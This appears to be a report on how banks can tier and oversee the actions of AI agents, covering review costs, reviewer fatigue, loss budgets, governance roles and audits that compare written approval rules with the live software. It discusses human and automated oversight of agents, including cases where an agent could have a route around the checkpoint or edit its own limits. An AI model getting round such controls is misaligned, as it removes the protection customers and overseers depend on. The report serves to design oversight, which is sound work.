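A test on past data shows whether the table is sensible, but not whether the live software follows it. IMDA's advice on deploying the open-source agent OpenClaw includes attempting disallowed actions to check that the restrictions work. A bank could do this on a copy of its systems, before launch and after every rule change, by having the agent try to send a statement to an outside address.

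## Low-value actions that cannot be undone

A £40 instant payment to a stranger is hard to tier because the amount is trivial but the bank will probably never get it back. There are two opposite positions on such payments.

One position is that a person must check every irreversible action before it happens, because a mistake can't be corrected once the money has gone. A literal reading of IMDA's guidance supports this position.

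The other position is that the bank should accept small expected losses. Banks already write off small sums that would cost more to pursue than they are worth, and losing £40 to an irreversible payment costs the same as losing it any other way.

### 20,000 payments of £40

Suppose an agent makes 20,000 instant payments of £40 a day, 0.2% of them go to the wrong account, and the bank recovers nothing. The bank would lose £1,600 a day on 40 wrong payments. If a review costs £2, reviewing every payment would cost £40,000 a day. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 8p of expected loss per payment, so on these figures it is not worth reviewing them all. At £30 an hour, £2 buys four minutes, so the bank would also need nearly 180 full-time reviewers.

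Suppose a faulty software update attaches the wrong account number to every payment for a day. The bank loses £800,000, more than the £584,000 that ordinary errors cost in a year. The bank could not have predicted this from the 0.2% error rate, because it measured that rate on days when errors were independent. Without a limit, the agent could lose another £800,000 the next day, so the bank cannot justify giving it unlimited freedom either.

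The faulty update still doesn't justify requiring approval for every payment. Even with perfect reviewers, this would pay for itself only if such a day occurred about once every three weeks.

If the bank accepts the ordinary errors, it also has to cover the losses. Forty payments a day don't reach the right person, and someone waiting for £40 may need it for food, so the bank has to find these people and pay them again quickly.

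### What reviewers miss when errors are rare

Reviewers would also catch fewer errors than the calculation assumes, because errors would be rare. At four minutes per payment, each reviewer would check about 110 payments a day and see a wrong one every four or five days.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how rarity affects experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 breast scans, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

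The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they had more reason to be careful with what seemed to be real patients, so motivation is an unlikely explanation.

Human approval can become less reliable over a long session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands. Partway through, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so bank staff might do better, but they would review more than 50 payments in a morning.

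The same drift may occur over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

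A bank can watch for waning attention by recording how long each case is open on a reviewer's screen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers are paying less attention when review times shrink but approval rates hold steady, and it recommends rotating reviewers between tasks. Total waiting time would be a misleading measure, because it also includes time in the queue, which is probably why it more than tripled in the code study.

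Adding reviewers doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Training reviewers on cases where errors are common is more promising. In a second experiment, workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of their practice images showed one than when a fifth did. Earlier laboratory work summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but also caused more false alarms, which in a bank would mean staff refusing correct payments.

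### A delay before release

A delay lets staff or the customer cancel a wrong payment, but it also holds up correct ones. In the £40 example, the bank would delay 19,960 correct payments a day to have a chance of stopping 40 wrong ones. The delay won't stop any wrong payments if nobody checks them during it.

Banks in Singapore enforce the rule described earlier against rapidly draining an account with a more targeted delay. Since 15 October 2025, seven major retail banks have rejected digital payments that cross the limit or held them for 24 hours, along with all later payments from the account, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). Customers can cancel a held payment, or verify it with the bank if it is urgent. Otherwise the bank releases it automatically.

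The rule's minimum balance of S$50,000 excludes the customers with the least money. The banks chose it because a lower minimum could cause too many false alerts, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025).

Fintech News Singapore reported complaints from customers that the banks were holding genuine transfers, including transfers to the customers' own accounts at other banks. The banks replied that they can't confirm who owns an account at another bank, and that thieves have moved money through victims' own accounts.

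No one has published a figure for how much the hold has saved. The banks reported S$78 million in averted losses at its launch, but that covered all their security measures in the first seven months of 2025. Reported scams fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to CNA's *Over S$46 million in potential scam losses averted in joint operation* (2026), but the police and banks were taking many other measures at the time.

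UK banks can delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours, but only if they suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party, as CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains. A bank therefore can't use the power to hold every £40 payment or to gain time after a faulty update. The power's effect is unknown. It began in the same month as the UK's scam refund rules, and Frontier Economics evaluated only the refund rules. Frontier found that stronger fraud controls had made some payments slower or more awkward, but it found limited evidence of wider harm.

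### Recallable payments, batches and mandates

A slower payment method that allows recalls helps most after a faulty update, when the bank can try to recall thousands of payments together. Recalling a single mistaken payment is often not worth the effort, because a clerk who spends more than 80 minutes trying to recover £40 costs the bank more than the payment. The slower method also delays every correct payment.

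A person can also approve payments in batches. If the agent prepares a file of 20,000 payments, a 20-minute review costs £10. The software then rejects any payment that differs from the approved file, so a fault that changes account numbers after approval can't misdirect the money. If the fault changes them before approval, the total would still be the £800,000 the reviewer expects, so the approval screen has to show how many account numbers have changed since the last payment to the same people.

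People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of the plan rejections are probably disagreements about the approach rather than caught errors, so the gap only modestly supports batch approval.

A standing mandate extends this to future payments. A customer might authorise up to £40 a week to her window cleaner until June, and the software would check each payment against the payee, amount and end date. This saves repeated approvals, but one wrong mandate can produce many wrong payments, so creating or changing a mandate needs its own row in the matrix, with stricter controls. Singapore's banks exempt recurring standing instructions from the 24-hour hold, but they don't let customers exempt a payee by approving it in advance.

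### Confirmation by the customer

The customer often knows better than a reviewer whether £40 should go to a particular person. Asking her costs the bank very little and can catch a payment to the wrong person or one she never requested. But if each confirmation takes 15 seconds, 20,000 a day take up about 83 hours of customers' time, and customers can stop reading the requests, just as reviewers do. Confirmation also does little to stop scams in which the victim believes the payment is right.

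Warnings can work when the bank or police already suspect a scam. Singapore's police and five banks sent more than 3,300 text alerts to over 2,700 likely victims in July and August 2026. The police said the operation disrupted more than 400 scam attempts and prevented over S$46 million in potential losses. That averages roughly S$115,000 per attempt, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of asking every customer to confirm a £40 payment.

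Software can do part of the checking. The UK's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account, and Frontier reports that it covers about 99% of Faster Payments. After a faulty update, most names would probably stop matching, so the software could halt the agent within the first few payments. The check wouldn't catch a payment of the wrong amount to the right person.

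### Approval only for first-time payees

Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 payments go to payees the customer has never paid before, and these include half of the 40 errors. Reviewing them costs £2,000 a day and prevents at most £800 of losses. With a 2% error rate and perfect reviewers, a review breaks even on a £100 payment, so even this narrower rule costs more than it saves when the errors are ordinary £40 ones.

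The rule would, however, stop most of the damage from the faulty update. If the customers have never paid the wrong accounts before, the approval queue jumps from 1,000 payments to 20,000, and the money stays in the bank until somebody finds out why. The rule would miss a fault that sends the plumber's money to the landlord, because the customer has paid both before.

A waiting period can replace the reviewer. In March 2026, DBS introduced a 12-hour wait for adding payees, raising transfer limits and changing contact details, according to The Straits Times' *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for adding new payees*. The bank alerts the customer during the wait. OCBC has had a similar wait since 2022. A wait takes little staff time, but a customer can't pay a new plumber the same day.

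### A daily loss budget

A daily loss budget is the most the bank is prepared to lose in a day from one kind of action. Some errors take weeks to surface, so a cautious version counts every unchecked payment as lost. When the total value of unchecked payments reaches the budget, the agent stops until staff have checked ten of them.

| Budget | Payments between checks | Cost of checks per day | Loss if every payment is misdirected |
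|---|---|---|---|
| None | No checks | £0 | £800,000 |
| £80,000 | 2,000 | £200 | £80,000 |
| £20,000 | 500 | £800 | £20,000 |
| £4,000 | 100 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Approval of every payment | 0 | £40,000 | Close to £0 |

The last column assumes that staff notice the fault at the first check. Staff who caught only 13.6% of the wrong payments they saw, as in Anthropic's study, would still have a 77% chance of catching at least one of ten wrong payments if their misses were independent.

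If a faulty update happens once every 500 days, the £80,000 budget saves an average of £1,440 a day and costs £200 a day in checks. Tightening it to £20,000 saves another £120 a day but costs another £600. The tighter budget is worth it only if faults occur at least once every 100 days or the board can't tolerate an £80,000 loss. Either budget leaves the ordinary £1,600 a day almost unchanged.

The software also needs a way to stop early. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A bank could similarly halt its agent after 60 suspected errors in a day. If the agent averages 40 independent errors a day, chance alone would very rarely trigger the halt.

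A budget that resets every day can miss losses spread over several days. In an article carried by Singapore Law Watch, Alvin Chow, co-founder of a financial education company, said that he would keep his transfers below the threshold for Singapore's safeguard and, if necessary, spread them over a few days. He had an honest reason, but a thief could do the same. A small fault could also lose £19,000 a day without reaching a £20,000 budget. The bank therefore needs a weekly or monthly limit as well. When a budget runs out, correct payments stop too, so staff have to be available to clear the urgent ones.

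### One letter that reveals an address

Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and gives her bank her new address. Banks often write to the old address after a change, so that customers find out if a thief made the change. The agent drafts this letter and adds the new address, and her former partner opens it and learns where she lives.

The letter costs about a pound to send and moves no money. A daily loss budget doesn't help, because a bank can't accept even one such letter a day. Software that checks the address against the customer's record may let the letter through, since it was her address until yesterday. A reviewer reading hundreds of accurate letters would probably let it through too.

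Of the options for payments, customer confirmation works better here than a delay, which helps only if somebody knows what to look for. When a customer changes her address, the bank can ask whether anyone at the old address should not see the new one. If she says yes, a person can approve her letters before they are sent. If that applies to ten letters a day, reviewing them costs £20 a day. This safeguard won't work if the bank doesn't ask or the customer doesn't answer.

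The most reliable fix is to replace the agent's free-form letter with a fixed template that says the address has changed without giving the new one. The software can also reject any letter to the old address that contains the new address. This costs almost nothing per letter and protects customers who haven't told the bank they are at risk, so the bank can justify it without estimating the monetary value of a customer's safety.

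## Who sets, changes and reviews the tiers

A safeguard such as a fixed template for letters to an old address protects customers only while it stays in place. Someone in the bank has to choose it, someone else has to check that choice, and the bank has to notice if a developer removes the template a year later. Banks already divide this kind of risk work among three lines of defence. The business that takes a risk manages it, separate functions challenge the business, and internal audit checks both.

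### Who does what

| Who | What they do with the tiers | What they should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the risk appetite and the forbidden uses | The limit for each kind of refund |
| Business that runs the agent | Proposes tiers, pays for reviews and answers for the outcome | Final approval of its own proposals |
| Operational risk, compliance, conduct and model risk | Challenge the proposals and the evidence | Writing the tiers they will challenge |
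| Internal audit | Tests whether staff and software follow the matrix | Designing the matrix |

In the Financial Stability Board's draft, the boundaries set by a bank's board can include prohibited uses, such as "fully automated decision-making in critical business areas". The draft advises boards to consider an AI system's autonomy, its possible effect on customers, the law and the bank's dependence on suppliers. InfoCom reported that the final version still starts with the board and senior management and calls for clear roles. These practices are voluntary, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), an analysis of the draft, the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors.

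A board's risk appetite is most useful when staff can calculate limits from it, which they can't do from a statement such as "low appetite for AI risk". Suppose the board accepts a loss of at most £250,000 from any single fault in the bank's agents. If five payment agents share a language model, one fault could affect all five, so each can have at most £50,000 of unchecked payments at a time. The business can then propose tiers that fit within those limits.

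The teams that challenge the business look for different problems. Compliance staff check whether the bank is following the law, and conduct staff ask which customers an error would hurt. Model risk staff test the model, and operational risk staff look for failures in processes, systems and people. The Financial Stability Board draft says it is essential that testers, risk managers and auditors stay independent of the developers and have the skill and authority to challenge those developers. It also allows for smaller banks arranging the three lines of defence less formally.

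Singapore's MAS Guidelines similarly make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks, but a bank can use its existing committees instead of creating one for AI, according to The Business Times. The board and senior management also have to review AI policies regularly and set up internal reporting of incidents. The bank's AI inventory should name the people accountable for each system, The Straits Times reported.

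Project MindForge, an industry consortium that MAS convened in 2023, offers more practical advice. In March 2026 it published a toolkit that includes a detailed handbook on AI risk management (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). The handbook covers roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI. According to a passage that Fintech News Singapore quotes, institutions are typically accountable for AI they buy as well as AI they build, as in the MAS Guidelines. A separate Executive Handbook covers institution-wide governance. Linklaters notes that the consortium wrote it to support the proposed Guidelines, so a bank that follows it should check its arrangements against the final text.

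### Whether model risk or operational risk should lead

Several functions challenge the tiers, so one of them has to lead. Model risk could lead because its staff already keep an inventory of models and know how to test them independently. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* reports that MAS encourages independent validation or peer review before deployment, depending on how material the risk is. Operational risk teams rely heavily on records of past losses, which a new agent doesn't have. If an agent gets 8% of refunds wrong, model testers can find out before any customer does.

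The case for operational risk is that an action can go wrong even if the model works perfectly. Software can send a payment twice, or a tired reviewer can approve the wrong one. Neither Knight Capital's losses nor Citibank's Revlon payment involved a language model. Deloitte warns that uncontrolled automation can create "silent process errors at high volume". *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a non-policy research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, focuses on the deployed system rather than the model. It considers what the system can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect.

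MAS also acknowledged this overlap in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which describes managing AI model risk as intrinsically linked to managing the risks of the systems that use the models. Dividing the work according to the numbers used to set the tiers would settle much of the dispute.

| Input | Who supplies it | Who challenges it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | The business, from audited cases | Model risk |
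| Reviewers' catch rate (d) | The business, from planted errors | Operational risk |
| Cost of a review (c) | The business | Finance |
| Recoverable share (r) | Payments staff and lawyers | Operational risk |
| Customer impact | The business | Conduct and compliance |

Operational risk is better placed than model risk to lead on action tiers, because most of these inputs depend on the process around the model. Model risk should lead on the agent's materiality tier and be able to impose a stricter floor when test results are poor. US banks have another reason to choose this arrangement, because the US guidance on model risk now appears to exclude agents.

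### One matrix or one for each business line

The Financial Stability Board draft accepts centralised, decentralised and hybrid arrangements for AI in general. It associates central control with consistent standards, and local control with flexibility and expertise in the business.

The best argument for central control of an approval matrix is that a customer may have accounts in several divisions, and a thief can steal from all of them. Suppose the retail, wealth and small-business divisions each let an agent pay out £5,000 a day from a customer's accounts without approval. A thief who takes over the logins of someone with accounts in all three could take £15,000 in a day without exceeding any division's limit.

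But one set of amounts can't suit every business. A corporate client may pay a £200,000 invoice every morning, while a payment of that size from a pensioner's account is alarming. A central team can also be slow, and may demand the same paperwork for a refund rule as for a new trading system. ASIFMA (2026), a trade body for Asian capital markets, similarly complained that the MAS draft could impose full AI governance on low-impact internal tools.

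One case study in the Financial Stability Board draft supports more central control. A large, unnamed international bank found that decentralised development had limits as its use of AI grew. It set up a central AI group that reports to the chief executive, coordinates deployment across business lines and applies the same risk and compliance standards throughout. The bank considered the change a success, but this is one bank's experience with AI development as a whole, and it doesn't show that a central matrix leads to fewer wrong payments.

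A hybrid of central and local control works best for action tiers. A central team can own the list of forbidden actions, the scoring scales and the running totals for each customer, while each business sets its own thresholds below a central maximum. No named bank appears to have published a full approval matrix for agents or said which roles can change one. The Financial Stability Board draft describes some unnamed banks that record each agent's tools and guardrails in a central inventory, and others that use less AI and keep their inventories in spreadsheets.

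### Whether a business can loosen its own tiers

The business that runs the agent sees the approval queue every day. If staff have approved 5,000 small refunds and auditors found nothing wrong with them, waiting two months for a committee to raise the limit wastes money and annoys customers. The business is also accountable for the result, so it has a reason to be careful.

However, the business benefits immediately from fewer reviews, while the losses may come later or fall on customers. A manager with a cost target for this quarter can loosen a tier and move to another job before the first complaint arrives. The person who benefits from a looser tier therefore shouldn't approve it.

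Any accountable manager should be able to make a tier stricter at once and explain the change the next day, because a manager who suspects a fault shouldn't have to wait for permission to hold payments. This shouldn't apply to protective actions such as fraud freezes.

A bank can also let business teams set their own limits within a range approved in advance. For example, it might let the refunds team choose any limit up to £100 if an audit of 600 refunds finds no errors, which indicates an error rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. But a team that keeps drawing new samples will eventually pass by luck. If the true error rate is exactly 0.5%, a single audit has about a 5% chance of finding no errors, but the chance that at least one of ten audits finds none is about 40%. Somebody outside the team should therefore choose the sample and count every attempt.

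### Personal accountability

Since 2016 the UK's Senior Managers Regime has made named executives answerable for parts of a bank. Regulators approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can penalise her for failing to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that failure, so she isn't automatically liable when an AI agent pays the wrong person.

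A bank can easily leave it unclear which executive is responsible for an agent's refunds. The head of retail banking owns the refunds, the chief operations officer runs the systems, and another executive may be responsible for model risk. IMDA warns that involving many people in an agent's development and operation can diffuse accountability. The bank's records should therefore name one senior manager who is accountable for each agent's tiers, even if several functions have to agree to a change.

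In 2023 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. He had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready for the move. A manager who accepts a supplier's word that an agent can't exceed its limits could face similar criticism.

Singapore's approach is less strict. Under MAS guidelines in force since 2021, financial institutions should identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and make them accountable for their staff's conduct. Breaching these guidelines isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses the institution. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is closer to the British one. Since March 2024, it has required senior bank executives to take reasonable steps, and regulators can disqualify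 those who don't.

Personal accountability could also make the tiers worse. A nervous manager may demand approval for every action because this looks careful, even if reviewers then have too little time to read each request properly. A dated record of the evidence and objections is a better defence, because it shows why the manager thought the control would work.

### How a tier changes, step by step

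Suppose the refunds team wants to raise the agent's limit from £50 to £100. Staff currently review 120 refunds a day between those amounts, and the average refund is £75.

1. **Proposal.** The team writes down the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change and the agents it affects.
2. **Evidence.** The team tests the new limit on past refunds. At £4 a review, the change saves £480 a day. If 1% of these refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, it also adds £72 a day in losses, so the bank saves £408.
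3. **Independent challenge.** Operational risk points out that a shared fault could make all 120 refunds wrong, at a cost of £9,000 a day, and asks for a lower running total. Model risk notices that half of the evidence comes from an older version of the model and asks for new tests.
4. **Approval.** A person with enough delegated authority, who doesn't work for the refunds team, accepts or refuses the change. It goes to the board only if it would exceed the risk appetite.
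5. **Coding.** A developer enters the rule in the software that blocks or releases actions, and a second person checks it. The agent must have no way to edit its own limits.
6. **Test.** On a copy of the system, staff try refunds of £99.99, £100 and £100.01, and one for a fee that doesn't exist. The bank then applies the new limit to a small share of customers.
7. **Dated record.** The bank stores the rule under a new version number, with the evidence, the objections, the approver's name and the date of the next review.

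IBM recommends releasing changes to AI systems in general to a small group and setting rollback criteria in advance, so that the bank can isolate a faulty version within minutes. In this example, the software could restore the £50 limit if auditors found three wrong refunds among the first 100. Each entry in the agent's log should include the version number of the matrix. Otherwise, an investigator looking at an £80 refund six months later won't know whether it was within the limit on the day it was made.

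### When the written matrix and the software differ

The board and the risk functions approve a written matrix, but only the version coded into software can stop a payment. The two can differ from the start if the document says "over £100" and the developer codes "£100 or more". They can also diverge later if a developer loosens a rule to clear a backlog and forgets to restore it, or if staff change the document without telling the developers. If the payment system and the software around the agent each keep a copy of the rules, someone may update only one.

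Some written limits are never built into the software, as with Knight Capital's $2 million limit. In *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the software company LatticeFlow AI lists controls from the June 2026 version of IMDA's framework. One is to enforce an agent's limits through its authorisation rather than its instructions. An auditor who finds a limit only in the agent's instructions should therefore treat it as missing.

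Auditors can begin by exporting the live rules and comparing them with the approved version. Software can repeat this every night and report any difference. But rules that match the approved version can still assign the wrong tier, for instance if the software checks them in a different order. Auditors should therefore also apply the written matrix to last month's actions themselves and compare the results with the tiers the software applied.

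Auditors should check every action rather than a sample. If the live code differs from the approved document on one action in 2,000, a random sample of 100 has only a 5% chance of including such an action. Checking every action takes little extra work once auditors have written the program. They should write it from the approved document, because a program copied from the live code would repeat its mistakes.

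This comparison would still miss actions that never passed through the checkpoint. To find those, auditors have to take every ledger entry and payment made under the agent's identifier and look for the matching decision in the checkpoint's log. A payment without one means the agent has another route to the payment system. Auditors also need to check who could approve the held actions, because a supervisor who moved to marketing in March may still have her approval rights in November.

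### What should trigger a review

A bank can review the whole matrix once a year and the rows for outgoing payments more often, but some events require a review before the next scheduled one.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What the bank should check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | The error rate, and whether errors occur together | Repeat the tests, with a stricter floor until they finish |
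| New tool | The actions the agent can take | Add rows, and test the tool in combination with the old ones |
| Incident or near miss | Confidence in the existing controls | Whether the same fault affects other actions or agents |
| Higher payment limit | The largest possible loss from one payment | The bank's own cap on each payment system |
| New liability law | Who pays for an error, and how soon | Money set aside for refunds, and any tier based on the bank's own loss |
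| Longer review queue | The time reviewers spend on each case | The catch rate and the number of reviewers |

The bank may not know that a trigger has occurred. Fintech News Singapore warns that an institution's AI may be running on a supplier's update that the institution never approved. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, and the software can hold the agent's actions if the model's version number changes unexpectedly.

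Near misses deserve as much attention as losses, and the Financial Stability Board draft suggests treating relevant ones as triggers. Suppose a reviewer rejects a £48,000 payment because the agent misread an invoice for £4,800. The bank loses nothing, but the same error on a £48 invoice would produce a £480 payment, which may fall below the threshold for review, so nobody would see it.

A change outside the bank can also remove a safeguard overnight. A US bank that relied on the RTP network's limit to stop a runaway payment lost that protection when the network raised the limit. A bank can schedule a review for each possible change it knows about in advance, such as MAS's 2027 consultation on agents and the UK decision on scam refund rules.

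### What approval rates can and can't show

Between reviews, the bank can watch how people and software use the matrix, including overrides, which release an action that a rule or a reviewer had stopped. Overrides should never be possible for forbidden actions.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and rejection rates | Staff approve nearly everything | The agent makes few errors |
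| Overrides | One manager makes most of them | She covers the night shift |
| Time per review | Staff approve in seconds when they should read a document | The case is a simple repeat |
| Errors by tier | More errors in the log tier than in the hold tier | Auditors checked more of the log tier |

Errors by tier is the most useful of these measures, but only if auditors check a random sample from every tier. Otherwise, the log tier can appear free of errors because nobody looks for any.

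A near-100% approval rate is the easiest to misread. If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the approval rate is

1 − p × d

Two very different teams can have the same rate.

| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 8% |
| Catch rate (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Errors approved per 10,000 proposals | 20 | 720 |

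Auditors can distinguish these teams by checking approved actions, but not by looking at the approval rate. In a random sample of 100 approved actions from each team, they would have about an 18% chance of finding an error from the good team and would almost certainly find at least one from the poor team. Planted errors would also distinguish the teams and test the reviewers directly. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight to check that it stays effective.

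The bank can still use the approval rate to work out how much it spends on review for each action it stops. At £4 a review and a 99.2% approval rate, it spends £500 per rejection. A software check or a smaller sample would probably be better value if the rejected actions are £60 refunds, but £500 may be worth paying to stop an account closure. Sudden changes in the rate also matter. If approvals fall from 99.2% to 90% on the morning after a model update, the bank should halt the agent before investigating the cause.
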